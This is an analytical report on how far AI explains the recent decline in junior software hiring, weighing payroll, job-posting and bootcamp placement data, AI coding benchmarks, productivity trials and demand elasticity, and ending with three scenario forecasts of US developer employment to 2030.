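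This objection applies to the best-known study of companies that adopt AI, in which Hosseini Maasoum and Lichtinger used CVs and job postings to compare adopters with other companies. *Generative AI and the Reorganization of Labor Demand* (2026) reports that junior employment fell relative to senior employment at the adopters, mainly because they hired fewer juniors. It also describes the counter-argument that some estimates of lost junior jobs reflect a broad hiring slowdown rather than AI. Comparing adopters with non-adopters helps only if that slowdown affected both groups equally. If adopters were mostly technology companies that had over-hired, their junior employment would have fallen faster even without AI.

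The payroll study is less vulnerable because it also compares young people with each other. But graduates enter exposed jobs at 22 or later, while many people in less exposed jobs start at 18, so a hiring freeze hurts the exposed group more. Brynjolfsson and colleagues reply that they found a similar gap among 18- to 21-year-olds and in jobs that don't require a degree. That answers part of the objection, though the youngest group is small and its numbers fluctuate.

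### Programmers of all ages

Crane and Soto, economists at the Federal Reserve Board, used the Current Population Survey, the government's monthly household survey, to examine whether the whole occupation had suffered, not just its youngest members. Their category of "coders" covers about 3.7 per cent of American workers, including developers, database administrators and some scientists.

Before ChatGPT, the number of coders grew by about 4.9 per cent a year. Afterwards, it grew by about 1 per cent a year, which is 3.9 points slower. Over-hiring and high interest rates should shrink a company's whole staff, whereas AI that writes code should reduce the share who are coders. To remove the effect of struggling industries, the researchers calculated how many coders there would have been if each industry had kept the same share of them in its workforce. After this adjustment, the slowdown was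 still 3.2 points a year.

The difference between the two numbers is the part of the slowdown that came from the industries' own troubles. Across the economy, that part was 0.7 of the 3.9 points, or about 17 per cent. In industries where more than a tenth of the staff are coders, the slowdown was 6.2 points before the adjustment and 3.6 after it, so about 43 per cent came from the industries' troubles. AI could account for at most the remaining 57 per cent there, and less if offshoring or the tax change also reduced the share of coders.

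Crane and Soto partly address the tax explanation. They found an adjusted slowdown of 3.0 points even in industries with few coders, where the tax rule should have mattered less. Their result is more sensitive to which occupations count as coding. When they used a broader or narrower definition, the estimates mostly kept the same sign but lost statistical significance in about half the tests.

Over three years, a slowdown of 3 points a year implies roughly 500,000 fewer coding jobs than there would otherwise have been. Coder employment was still growing, and many of the people who didn't become coders will have found other jobs, some of which may use the same skills, so the figure isn't a count of people put out of work by AI. It also covers all ages, and Crane and Soto don't estimate how much of the shortfall fell on beginners.

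The timing fits AI only roughly. The gap between actual and expected coder employment became large in mid-2024, a plausible delay if companies waited to see whether the tools worked. But a formal test for a change in trend put the break in June 2022, five months before ChatGPT. Crane and Soto suspect that the test merged the end of the pandemic and a later AI effect into one break. They may be right, since the sample is so noisy, but a break before ChatGPT is still evidence against AI as the initial cause.

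They also suggest how AI could reduce hiring before it can do the work. Hiring and firing are expensive, so a company that expects AI to replace some tasks within a year or two may stop recruiting now. AI could therefore have affected hiring in 2023, when its abilities were modest. But this can't easily explain weak junior hiring in the first half of 2022, when few managers had reason to expect AI to replace those tasks.

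### What the job postings show

Two other groups at the Federal Reserve found little sign of an AI effect in job advertisements. The New York Fed's *Do Job Postings Show Early Labor‑Market Effects of AI?* (2026) used listings from the data company Lightcast to compare postings for occupations more and less exposed to AI. Postings for the more exposed occupations fell further, but the decline began before ChatGPT's release and the gap stopped growing after 2023. Within those occupations, junior and senior postings moved roughly together up to 2025. The New York Fed concluded that AI may have contributed to the slowdown but was "not the main driver".

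Liu and Webber (2026), in *AI Adoption and Firms' Job-Posting Behavior*, looked at employers instead of occupations. They followed postings by about a million companies between September 2023 and November 2025, and counted a company as an adopter if it had asked for AI skills in an earlier posting. Adopters posted no fewer jobs afterwards. Taken literally, the estimates imply that AI raised postings by about 0.1 per cent in 2025. But they cover all the jobs at a company, so a company that replaced ten junior programmers with ten salespeople would appear unchanged. Companies that advertise for AI specialists are also likely to have money to expand.

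Job postings and payroll records can show different trends even when both are accurate. One advertisement can lead to several hires or to none, and Brynjolfsson and colleagues warn that AI may encourage employers to post jobs they don't seriously intend to fill. An employer could also keep advertising a junior job but give it to someone with three years' experience. Payroll records would then show fewer young people while the number of junior postings stayed the same.

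More recent postings do show beginners falling behind. Indeed Hiring Lab (2026), the job site's research group, found that across all occupations, senior postings rose by 13.5 per cent between January 2025 and May 2026, while entry-level postings fell by 6.3 per cent. In software development, 69.3 per cent of postings in early 2026 were for senior positions, compared with about 14 per cent in the whole economy. The New York Fed's data on junior and senior jobs end in 2025, so the two findings may describe different periods. If so, a general slump came first and the shift away from beginners came later, when AI was better.

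Tech Times UK's *Is the Entry-Level Tech Job Dying?* (2026) reports a similar contrast, with American software listings up 15 per cent and young developers' employment down 20 per cent. A forecaster who saw only the listings would think the market was recovering.

Investors' figures are more dramatic and less reliable. SignalFire, a venture capital firm, reports that hiring of new graduates and other entry-level staff at 12 large technology companies was about 65 per cent lower than in 2019, according to Startup Fortune's *Big Tech Quietly Stopped Hiring Junior Coders, and the Data Proves It* (2026). Engineering hiring was down by only 11 per cent. The gap is suggestive, but it doesn't measure the decline for junior engineers, because the first figure covers entry-level jobs of every kind and the second covers engineers of every level. A comparison with 2019 also can't separate the effect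 of AI from that of anything else that happened in those seven years. SignalFire invests in start-ups, which gives it an interest in stories about how technology is changing work.

### What managers say they would do

Researchers can ask employers directly whether they would use AI instead of hiring juniors, though the answers may not match what employers do. In *Will AI Replace Juniors?* (2026), managers rated their willingness to use AI for a task instead of hiring another entry-level employee. Their willingness was 0.54 points lower on a five-point scale for more complex tasks.

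This suggests that the simpler a beginner's job is, the more AI threatens it. A bootcamp graduate who would once have started with small fixes and simple web pages is therefore more exposed than one who joins a complicated project. But companies have usually given newcomers the simple work first because that is how they learn. Nicholas Mattei, who teaches computer science at Tulane, told Hollingsworth and Forster that companies now want graduates who can skip the junior role.

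### Evidence from other countries

Countries without America's tax rule or visa policy offer a useful comparison. *Young Workers in Jobs Exposed to Generative Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes French records of permanent contracts, which show fewer hires and fewer terminations among young people in highly exposed jobs. The American payroll data show the same combination. French employers didn't face the American tax change, so it can't be a general explanation for weak youth hiring in exposed jobs, though it may have made hiring worse in the United States.

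The same paper explains why a drop in young hires without a rise in dismissals doesn't identify AI as the cause. An employer might freeze hiring because of a recession, or stop replacing people who leave because a tool has made their work unnecessary, and both produce this pattern. In Sweden, the law also tends to protect employees with longer service, so a company that shrinks for any reason may lose its youngest workers first. Researchers there do not treat a decline among the young as proof that technology replaced them.

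The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites a Danish study that found no relationship between AI and overall employment, and a British one that found that companies highly exposed to AI slowed their hiring, especially of juniors. These findings don't conflict, because young workers are a small part of the workforce. Even the American payroll data show no fall in total employment.

The fall was larger in South Korea, where IT postings dropped by 43 per cent between 2023 and 2024 and only 4.4 per cent of postings were for entry-level jobs, according to *Who Will Become the Next Senior?* (2026). Korean workers use AI unusually heavily, so AI is a plausible cause. But leading technology companies, which had traditionally recruited graduates in yearly groups, also switched to hiring experienced people as needed. That change could produce the same numbers, and the paper cautions that it is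 hard to establish AI as the cause.

### Bootcamp results as a timing check

Bootcamps provide a clearer test of timing than employment statistics because their graduates all start looking for a first job on a known date. One graduate, Davis, finished a course around the end of 2022. By late May 2023, almost six months later, he had gotten only two interviews, although earlier students had told him they got jobs before finishing (Fast Company Middle East). By then, technology companies had announced about 208,000 job cuts that year, and ChatGPT had been out for six months.

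The most striking figures are for Codesmith, one of the more expensive schools. In *Full Archive*, a collection of Reddit posts, michaelnovati puts its placement rate at 70 per cent for 2022 and 29 per cent for 2023, and says enrolment fell by more than half. The writer is a persistent critic of the school, and another post in the collection gives a 43 per cent chance of finding a job within ten months. Different courses or time limits may explain the gap between these rates, so it is more certain that placement fell than by how much.

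Even someone who graduated in December 2023 would have reached the six-month limit in June 2024, and a one-year limit in December 2024. Capable coding agents arrived after that. If the figures are roughly right, the whole fall from 70 to 29 per cent came before AI could do a junior programmer's job without close supervision. Employers did have chat assistants and code-suggestion tools, and some may have hired fewer juniors because they expected better ones. Momentum's employers had already blamed AI during 2023. But over-hiring, interest rates and competition from laid-off programmers are more plausible explanations for a drop that large and early.

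A change in who enrolled may also account for some of the fall in the placement rate. Codesmith's *Against the Odds*, the school's own account of its 2023 and 2024 results, reports that many part-time students already work in related technical jobs and aren't looking for a new one straight away. If these students make up a growing share of enrollment, the placement rate falls even when beginners find jobs at the same rate as before.

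Launch School, a smaller competitor, did much better. In michaelnovati's account, its rate fell from about 95 per cent to about 75, a relative fall of about a fifth, compared with nearly three-fifths at Codesmith. If AI had simply made beginners unnecessary, it should have hurt both schools' graduates severely. Employers seem to have become choosier, hiring mainly those whose ability they trusted. This is typical of a market with too many applicants, whatever the cause. But only three schools published 2023 results to the common standard, so these two may not represent the industry.

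Later graduates faced a different market. *From bootcamp to bust*, a Reuters story that The Star reprinted in August 2025, begins with Jonathan Kim, who had applied for more than 600 software jobs in about 50 weeks. He started looking around the summer of 2024 and was still looking as coding agents came into use, so AI could have played a larger part in his search than in those of earlier graduates. To measure that part, a forecaster would need to compare placement rates for people who finished in 2025 with those for 2023. If the rates stayed low as hiring of experienced developers recovered, AI would be the most likely reason.

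### A range for AI's share

The Indeed figures allow a rough calculation. Suppose junior software postings stood at 100 in early 2022 and halved by the end of 2023, as software postings did overall. Suppose they then fell by another 6.3 per cent, as entry-level postings did across the whole economy. They would end at 47, a total fall of 53 points. If they had instead risen after 2023 at the same rate as senior postings, they would have reached 57. About 10 points of the fall would therefore be due to whatever made employers favour experienced workers.

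| What AI caused | Points out of 53 | Share of the fall |
|---|---|---|
| Half of the later gap and none of the early fall | 5 | 9% |
| All of the later gap and none of the early fall | 10 | 19% |
| All of the later gap and a fifth of the early fall | 20 | 37% |

The payroll data give higher estimates of AI's share. Of the 30 points that young people in the most exposed jobs lost after mid-2020, 17 came after the pandemic boom had fully unwound. If AI caused all 17, its share of the loss is 57 per cent. If it caused only half of them, as the adjustment for education would suggest, its share is about 28 per cent. These figures cover all exposed occupations and measure people in work rather than job postings. Software probably had a larger boom than most of those occupations, which would make AI's share lower there.

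A reasonable range for AI's share of the fall in junior software hiring since early 2022 is therefore 10 to 50 per cent, with 30 per cent as a working figure. Its share of the change since 2024 is probably larger, perhaps half or more, because the payroll gap for young workers has kept widening even as interest rates have eased and hiring of experienced workers has picked up. A forecast that starts in 2026 should rely more on the recent share, because most of the correction from the pandemic boom is over.

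Better records would narrow the range most. Payroll data for every American employer, with each worker's age, occupation and date of first programming job, would show whether beginners had moved to small companies outside ADP's sample. The date of first programming job would also let researchers count a 30-year-old career changer as a beginner. Records of when each company started using AI, instead of estimates from its job advertisements, would show whether junior hiring fell before or after the tools arrived.

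Researchers can use existing data to test whether the tax rule held back junior hiring, because the rule was reversed in 2025. Companies that employ many developers in the United States gained the most when the immediate deduction returned. If the old rule had held back junior hiring, these companies should have started hiring more beginners within a year or so, relative to similar companies that do little research. If they hired only experienced developers, the rule was probably not what kept beginners out.

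## Deciding which lessons carry over to AI

Bootcamps made it cheaper to learn programming, but people still did the work. Some lessons from bootcamps, such as that schools tend to overstate their results, apply whether people or AI do the programming. Others assume that employers will still need graduates, which AI makes doubtful. How doubtful depends on what AI can now do, how much more software customers buy when it gets cheaper, and whether AI takes over the easy or the difficult parts of the job.

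### What coding agents can do

METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, measures coding ability by the length of task a model can complete. It pays skilled professionals to do each task, times them, and estimates how a model's chance of success falls as tasks get longer. A model's time horizon is the task length at which that chance is 50 per cent. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, report that time horizons are doubling about every 3.6 months. The longest time horizon was about an hour in March 2025, and public models now reach up to 27 hours on a new set of harder tasks.

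At that rate the horizon grows tenfold in a year. It nearly doubles during a 14-week bootcamp and triples during a six-month job search. Over a four-year degree it would grow about 10,000-fold, to more than a century of full-time work. No one could test a prediction like that, so a forecaster can reasonably extend the trend over a short course but not over a degree.

A horizon of 27 hours also doesn't mean that AI can do half of all 27-hour jobs. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that its tasks are self-contained and have clear success criteria, and that the people timed on them start with no knowledge of the project. The horizon is therefore closer to what a new hire or freelancer could do in that time than to what someone who knows the code could do. This matters for bootcamps because their graduates are new hires. They learn the code after a few months,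 but an employer has to pay them while they do.

The doubling time is more reliable than the horizons themselves. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalysed METR's data and found that the doubling time changed by less than 10 per cent under every assumption tried, while errors in the human times could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 either way. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) concludes that the tenfold increase from three minutes to 30 was much easier to achieve than the one from 30 minutes to five hours, because tasks that take people two minutes are almost as hard for AI as tasks that take them 30.

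Figures from inside AI companies are far lower. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares an extrapolation of METR's trend with OpenAI's data on how its own researchers use agents. Both estimate the length of task that agents can complete 80 per cent of the time. For the best models in September, the extrapolation gave 26.7 hours, 133 times OpenAI's central estimate of about 12 minutes. When Naam compared similar models, the ratio was still 33. Some of the real tasks may have been impossible for anyone, an objection Naam discusses. They were also research tasks, and most beginners get easier ones. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that agents at OpenAI completed 46 per cent of research tasks lasting two to four hours, but failed 75 per cent of complex coding tasks on the software that runs trained models.

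Tests on freelance projects are closer to the market. For *Remote Labor Index*, Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues (2025) collected 240 completed projects that had taken professionals a median of 11.5 hours and cost an average of $633. Human evaluators judge whether a reasonable client would accept the AI's version as at least equal to the professional's. The best agent met this standard on 2.5 per cent of projects in October 2025. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports 15.8 per cent for Claude Fable 5, and Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) reports 41.3 per cent for Fable 5.2.

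The index covers architecture, video and jewellery design as well as web apps and data analysis, so its success rates aren't rates for programming. It also leaves out back-end development, which most bootcamps teach but evaluators can't easily judge in a web browser. AI's success rate on the index doesn't fall as projects get longer, so a forecaster can't convert a time horizon into the share of freelance work AI can do.

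The index can, however, be used to estimate roughly what a client would pay. The Center for AI Safety allowed Fable 5 up to $150 per project. Suppose a client spends $150 on an AI attempt and hires a freelancer for $633 if it fails. At a success rate of 15.8 per cent, the average cost is $683, which is more than hiring the freelancer straight away. At 41.3 per cent it is $522, a saving of about 18 per cent. The client breaks even at about 24 per cent, a rate that the best models passed in 2026. This calculation leaves out the time the client spends checking the result. It also assumes that Fable 5.2 needs the same budget and is equally likely to succeed on cheap and expensive projects.

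### Productivity in software teams

Most programmers use AI as a tool rather than hand over whole projects, and its effect on their output is much less clear than the growth in what AI can do alone. The most repeated figure comes from a GitHub experiment in which 95 developers built a simple web server, and those using its Copilot assistant finished 55 per cent faster. *Vibe Coding* (2026), a review of the field, points out that this was a single two-hour exercise. In later trials covering 4,867 developers at Microsoft, Accenture and another large company, average output rose by 26 per cent. But *One Developer Is All You Need* (2026) notes that juniors made most of the gains, while seniors who knew their code well gained little or nothing.

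METR found that in the first half of 2025, experienced open-source developers took about 20 per cent longer when they used AI on projects they knew, although they thought it had made them faster. METR (2026) then started a larger trial with newer tools, but so many developers refused to work without AI that it considers the result unreliable. The people who gain most from AI are probably the least willing to give it up, so a trial without them will understate the gain. METR thinks AI probably did more for developers' speed in early 2026 than in early 2025.

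Results from other field experiments also conflict. *Adoption and Impact of Command-Line AI Coding Agents* (2026) describes some that found no significant change in the number of code changes developers completed, and one that found a significant rise. The results conflict partly because researchers measure different things. In *Fragmented Markers, Mixed Results*, Wittig (2026) counted 187 measures of productivity or related outcomes in the literature, while a typical study used only five.

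More code also doesn't always mean more useful software. *Vibe Coding* reports that in a 2024 survey of tens of thousands of developers, individuals felt more productive, but their organisations delivered software more slowly and less reliably. In *How Do Practitioners Build SE Agents?* (2026), one organisation went from about four million lines of AI-written code a year to a projected 15 million a month, a 45-fold increase, but could not say what the extra code was worth.

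For a forecast, 26 per cent is a sensible low estimate, because those trials used tools that could do much less than current agents. It implies that each piece of software needs about 21 per cent less labour (1 / 1.26 = 0.79). Halving the labour is a plausible higher estimate for work whose results are easy to check.

### What cheaper software does to the demand for programmers

Let *a* be the labour needed per piece of software, as a share of its old level, and *e* the demand elasticity. If the price falls in proportion to *a*, total demand for programmers' labour becomes *a* raised to the power (1 − *e*) times its old level. The table shows this multiple.

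| Labour per piece of software | Elasticity 0.5 | Elasticity 1 | Elasticity 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.79 (26 per cent more output) | 0.89 | 1.00 | 1.12 |
| 0.50 | 0.71 | 1.00 | 1.41 |
| 0.10 | 0.32 | 1.00 | 3.16 |

If AI halves the labour needed to write software, programmers lose 29 per cent of their work when the elasticity of demand is 0.5 and gain 41 per cent when it is 1.5. The forecast depends more on the elasticity as AI improves, so two forecasters who agree about what AI can do could disagree tenfold about the demand for programmers.

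The closest evidence on the elasticity is indirect. *The Customer Is the Builder* (2026) describes research that found more new applications in software marketplaces since AI coding tools arrived, but no matching rise in total use. If customers mostly divide the same amount of use among more apps, the elasticity for that kind of software is low. But marketplaces don't include the software that companies build for themselves, and a long list of unbuilt projects could make demand for that software much more elastic. A forecaster could estimate the elasticity from total spending on software. If nothing else has changed demand, spending rises as prices fall when the elasticity is above 1, and drops when it is below 1.

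The price of software may also fall by less than the labour needed to write it. Suppose programmers' pay makes up 60 per cent of the price, and the rest covers sales, servers and profit. Halving the labour then cuts the price by only 30 per cent. At an elasticity of 1, programmers would keep 71 per cent of their work instead of all of it, and they would need an elasticity of about 1.9 to keep it all. If the company also pays for AI, the price falls even less.

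This calculation no longer holds if AI also does the added work. With labour halved and an elasticity of 1.5, customers buy 2.83 times as much software. The 41 per cent gain assumes that people put the same half-share of labour into the additional 1.83 as into the original software. If AI produces all the additional software, people are left with half their old work, however much customers buy. To keep their old total, they would have to do about 55 per cent as much work on each additional piece as they still do on each original one. Calculators and spreadsheets made some kinds of office work cheaper but couldn't do the extra work that followed, whereas coding agents can do at least some of the extra programming. The rising success rate on freelance projects suggests that their share is growing.

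### Easy tasks and expert tasks

Beginners could have less work even if total demand for programmers rises. Suppose each piece of software takes 40 hours of junior labour and 60 hours of senior labour, AI removes 50 of these hours, and the elasticity is 1.5. Total demand rises from 100 hours to 141 whichever hours AI removes, but the split between junior and senior labour depends entirely on which hours it removes.

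| Hours AI removes per piece | Demand for juniors | Demand for seniors |
|---|---|---|
| 35 junior, 15 senior | 14, down from 40 | 127, up from 60 |
| 15 junior, 35 senior | 71, up from 40 | 71, up from 60 |

Autor and Thompson (2026), in *Expertise*, explain how such changes affect pay and the number of people who can enter an occupation. They treat a job as a bundle of tasks that require different levels of expertise. When a machine takes over the easy tasks, the remaining work is harder on average, so fewer people are qualified to do it and they earn more. When a machine takes over the expert tasks, more people can do the remaining work, and pay falls.

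Accounting clerks, for example, lost easy tasks when software took over much of their routine record-keeping, and their pay rose as their numbers fell. Taxi drivers lost the expert part of their job when satellite navigation made detailed knowledge of local streets unnecessary. Thompson told MIT Sloan that the result was "lower wages, but many more drivers". Autor and Thompson found the same two patterns across more than 300 American occupations between 1980 and 2018.

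Programming is hard to classify because the same task can be easy in one job and expert in another. Building a login page is routine for a senior developer but may be the hardest thing a bootcamp graduate can do. If junior and senior programmers are in effect separate occupations, an agent that builds login pages removes easy tasks from the senior job and expert tasks from the junior one. Senior pay should then rise, while junior pay should fall and more people should be able to do junior work, including some who never took a course.

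If they are instead two stages of one occupation, the agent takes over the easier work, so the minimum skill for entry rises and many newcomers no longer qualify. This account fits the decline in young workers' employment in exposed jobs better than the taxi example does. It also fits the fact that AI is still bad at deciding what is worth testing or building, which is usually a senior programmer's job. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that when METR asked models to design new tests of AI, METR's staff didn't consider a single one useful.

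Starting pay could help distinguish the two cases. If AI has made junior work easier, employers should hire more juniors at lower pay. If it has raised the entry requirement, they should hire fewer and pay them more. If hiring and pay both fall, employers' overall demand for beginners has probably dropped enough to outweigh either effect.

Juniors gained most from AI in the trial at Microsoft and Accenture, which seems to contradict the gloomier reading, but their advantage may last only while AI needs someone to operate it. Suppose a junior produces 50 units of work alone and 65 with an assistant that can do nothing by itself, so the employer gains 65 by hiring the junior. If an agent can later produce 60 units unaided, and the junior and the agent together still produce 65, hiring the junior adds only five. Hiring a senior who produces 130 with the same agent adds 70. Trials of assistants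 therefore can't establish how agents will affect junior hiring, even when they measure productivity correctly.

### Companies that stop training juniors

Employers have always had to wait for a junior programmer to become profitable. Suppose a junior costs a company $100,000 a year and does work worth $80,000 a year for the first two years, so that training the person costs $40,000. After that, the programmer is worth $15,000 a year more than the salary, because an experienced person who already knows the company's systems is hard to replace. The company recovers the $40,000 if the programmer stays for another two years and eight months.

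If AI can do the junior's work for $30,000 a year, the work is worth no more than that to the company. Two years of training then cost $140,000, and the junior would have to stay for more than nine years afterward for the company to recover the money. Few companies could count on that, especially when a competitor that didn't pay for the training can offer a higher salary. Each company saves money by hiring only experienced people, even though someone has to train them.

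*Short-Term Gain, Long-Term Fragility* (2026) argues that AI differs from earlier office technology because it often takes over the tasks on which beginners learn. Cash machines and word processors took over particular tasks but left other ways into the occupation. *Automation, AI, and the Intergenerational Transmission of Knowledge* (2025) puts this idea into a model of economic growth, in which experienced workers have tacit knowledge that newcomers can acquire only by working alongside them. Newcomers provide labour in exchange. If AI lets experienced workers work alone, they no longer need that labour and the exchange stops. Output can rise at first while the next generation learns less.

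The shortage would take years to appear. Suppose an industry has 400,000 senior programmers. Each year 5 per cent of them leave, and 20,000 juniors who have reached five years' experience replace them. If companies halve junior hiring in 2026, the number of seniors doesn't change until 2031. By 2036 it has fallen by 11 per cent, to about 355,000. To make up for that, each senior would have to produce about 13 per cent more than in 2026, which is half the gain in the Microsoft and Accenture trial. A serious shortage therefore also requires demand for senior work to grow. That could well happen, since demand for senior work more than doubled in the example where AI removed mostly junior hours.

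The main counter-argument is that AI may be able to replace senior programmers before a lack of juniors leads to a shortage of them. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that the company has built an automated "research intern" and aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028, three years before the first missing promotions in the example. If OpenAI succeeds, a company that trained juniors in 2026 will have paid for skills it can buy much more cheaply. But OpenAI has a commercial interest in the target, and AI research differs from maintaining a bank's payment system. The models' failure to design useful tests also suggests that senior judgement will take longer to automate than coding.

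Companies have to decide without knowing which will happen. If training a junior costs $140,000 and lacking a senior in 2031 would cost $300,000, training is worthwhile only if the company thinks it has at least a 47 per cent chance of still needing that senior. A company that puts the chance at 30 per cent should stop training. Others that read the same news about AI will probably stop too, and if they are wrong, they will all compete for the same few seniors. The bootcamp record gives little guidance on this decision, because bootcamps supplied beginners and relied on employers to turn them into experienced programmers.

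### Learning to program with AI

AI may also change how well people learn. An AI tutor can answer students' questions at any hour, which the free videos and tutorials of the 2010s couldn't do, but it can also do the exercises for them. In the best-known experiment, about 1,000 high-school students practised mathematics, some of them with GPT-4. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) reports that those with a basic version of the tutor did 48 per cent better on the practice problems but 17 per cent worse on a later exam without AI, so their practice results overstated how much they had learned.

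*Knowledge Markers* (2026), a programming study, found no such harm. Students solved a task without AI, with an AI tutor that gave advice but not solutions, or with a general-purpose model. Both groups with AI scored better on the exercise and felt less frustrated, but they didn't learn or understand more. *(Im)Paired Programming* (2026), however, found that coding agents raised productivity but harmed understanding.

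The design of the tool seems to matter. *AI Cosmos* (2026) randomly assigned 54 people to an ordinary chatbot, an AI teacher that withheld full solutions, or a system that also withheld them but included a place to write, run and debug code. People who used the third system improved most, whether they had started with low or high scores. However, each group had fewer than 20 people, and the researchers were testing their own system. Every group also used AI, so the result is a reason to prefer one AI tutor to another but doesn't show that AI teaches better than a good human teacher.

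Average results also hide differences between students. *Educating the Agentic Engineer* (2026) cites research in which AI helped capable beginners go faster, while struggling ones often finished with an "illusion of competence". It also cites a review of 58 studies of AI agents in programming education, about two-thirds of which reported superficial learning caused by over-reliance. If these findings hold for bootcamps, AI will widen the gap between the strongest and weakest graduates. Completion rates could rise even as the share of graduates who can work without AI falls.

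Yao (2026), in *When the Scaffold Stays On*, looked for such a split among 10,419 users of Codeforces, a website for programming practice and contests, between 2018 and 2025. The site can't stop people from using AI, but Yao linked its users to international contests that forbid it and supervise entrants in person. The patterns suggest that people who qualify for those contests tend to use AI alongside practice, while those who use it instead of practice fail to qualify. Yao didn't assign anyone to use AI, so determination may explain both how much people practised and how they used AI. Contestants at this level are also very different from typical bootcamp students.

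Many developers now refuse to work without AI, but unaided skill still matters, most of all when AI is wrong and nothing obvious fails. In *The Customer Is the Builder*, a physicist supervising a coding agent noticed that one of its calculations was physically invalid, although the code had passed its numerical tests. Someone who had learned only to get code past the tests would have accepted it. If employers mainly need people to catch such errors, AI may not have made it easier to learn the skill they will pay for, even though it has made it easier to learn to produce programs.

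### Which lessons survive

A lesson carries over if its cause is still present, even if the numbers have changed. It carries over in part if it now depends on a condition that bootcamps could take for granted, and it does not carry over if AI removes its cause.

| Lesson from the bootcamp record | Does it carry over? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Schools can open and close within a year or two | Yes | They still depend on applicants' confidence and the cost of recruiting |
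| Schools overestimate how many students they will graduate | Yes | They still make plans before students enrol |
| Placement rates depend on whom the school counts | Yes | Schools still earn money from enrolment |
| Bootcamp numbers react before degree numbers | Yes | A degree still takes about four years |
| Employers can lack experienced programmers and still reject beginners | Yes | AI now does more of the work that beginners used to get |
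| Free material doesn't replace a school | In part | AI can answer questions, but students with AI often do better exercises without learning more |
| Cheaper learning brings in more programmers | In part | It does so only if demand for beginners doesn't fall by more |
| A course adds far fewer programmers than it has graduates | In part | Many would still have found another way in, but the trials took place before AI could teach them |
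| Growing demand for software makes room for newcomers | In part | People, including juniors, would have to do enough of the added work |
| A first job leads to a senior one | In part | Employers may still need seniors but have less reason to train them |
| Other schools replace the places lost in a wave of closures | No | After 2017, demand for beginners was still growing |
| A small intake leads to scarce, well-paid graduates | No | AI can change demand several times before a degree student graduates |
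| A portfolio can make up for the lack of a computing degree | No | AI can build the portfolio |

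## Working out a forecast in numbers

A forecast of employed developers needs three numbers: how many there are now, what share of them leave each year, and how many people enter. They combine like this:

next year's stock = this year's stock × (1 − exit rate) + entrants

Suppose a country has 2 million developers, 4 per cent leave each year and 100,000 enter. After four years there are 2.08 million. If AI halves the number of entrants from the start, there are 1.89 million, which is only 9 per cent fewer.

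The gap keeps growing for decades. If the entry and exit rates stay constant, the stock moves towards the number of yearly entrants divided by the exit rate, which is 2.5 million with 100,000 entrants and 1.25 million with 50,000. It takes about 17 years to get halfway there, so a forecast to 2030 captures only a small part of the effect of a lasting fall in entry.

### Putting in the official numbers

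The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Occupational openings and separations* uses the same arithmetic in reverse, defining openings as new jobs plus the number of people who leave an occupation for good. WageDex's *Software Developer Job Outlook*, which republishes the bureau's data, gives 95,300 openings a year for developers alone between 2025 and 2035. Growth accounts for 17,470 of them. The other 77,830, about 4.3 per cent of average employment over the decade, replace people who leave.

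Applied to the 1,717,800 developers in 2025, these rates give 1.82 million in 2030 and 1.895 million in 2035. The simple formula's 2035 figure is within 3,000 of the official projection.

Adding the number of developers who left to the growth in the official count gives an estimate of recent entry. The count rose by 24,000 between 2024 and 2025. If 4.3 per cent of developers left, about 97,000 people entered. But fewer people have been leaving jobs exposed to AI, and if only 3.3 per cent left, about 80,000 entered.

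An "entrant" here is anyone new to the occupation, including an experienced web developer who changes job title. A "leaver" may be a developer who became a manager and can still program. The Bureau of Labor Statistics counted 110,800 computer programmers in 2025. If employers relabelled a tenth of them as developers, the formula would count about 11,000 entrants even though nobody had been hired.

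### Three scenarios

All three scenarios use the official rates for 2026 because the year is almost over. Those rates give 1.74 million developers. The scenarios differ from 2027 onwards. The official figure of 95,300 openings doesn't separate beginners from experienced arrivals, so the scenarios use a guess that beginners fill 70,000 of them.

In the **assistant** scenario, AI mostly helps programmers, and demand for software grows. Developers produce 26 per cent more, as in the Microsoft and Accenture trials, and the demand elasticity is 1.5. Employers then want 12 per cent more developers in 2030 than in 2025, which takes about 125,000 entrants a year. But computing enrolment has fallen by about a fifth since 2024, and because of the training lag, the fall would reduce the number of entrants in 2029 and 2030. The reduction would be about 7 per cent, since computing graduates make up about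 36 per cent of developers with degrees.

In *We are all Product Engineers now*, Seldo (2026) makes the bolder assumption that demand for software is unlimited. Seldo says dentists and schools have bad websites because they can't afford better ones. But Seldo also expects agents to take over all of software development, leaving people to work out what customers want. Unlimited demand would then create many jobs for developers only if that remaining work took a lot of people.

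In the **few beginners** scenario, AI removes most entry-level work while experienced staff stay in demand. Employers can't hire more experienced developers than there are, so the stock of developers depends on how many people enter the field. The number of beginners falls to 40,000 a year and then to 20,000, while 25,000 experienced people still arrive each year. A few more developers stay because pay improves.

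In the **replacement** scenario, AI does most software work at every level, and companies lay people off and leave many vacancies unfilled. It is hard to say how quickly this could happen. Patrick Molgaard, a professional forecaster for the online platform Metaculus, points to photographic process workers, whose numbers took five years to halve after 2010 even though their technology was already obsolete. That is a fall of about 13 per cent a year, a pace this scenario reaches in 2029.

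| | Assistant | Few beginners | Replacement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Demand for developers | 12% higher by 2030 | Strong for experienced staff only | Falls at every level |
| Entrants a year, 2027–28 | 125,000 | 65,000 | 40,000 |
| Entrants a year, 2029–30 | 116,000 | 45,000 | 10,000 |
| Share leaving each year | 4.3% | 4% | 7%, then 13.5% |
| Training lag | Too few graduates in 2029–30 | No effect, as graduates outnumber posts | Graduates keep arriving after the jobs have gone |
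| Developers in 2027 | 1.79 million | 1.73 million | 1.66 million |
| Developers in 2028 | 1.84 million | 1.73 million | 1.58 million |
| Developers in 2029 | 1.87 million | 1.71 million | 1.38 million |
| Developers in 2030 | 1.91 million | 1.68 million | 1.20 million |
| Change from 2025 | +11% | −2% | −30% |

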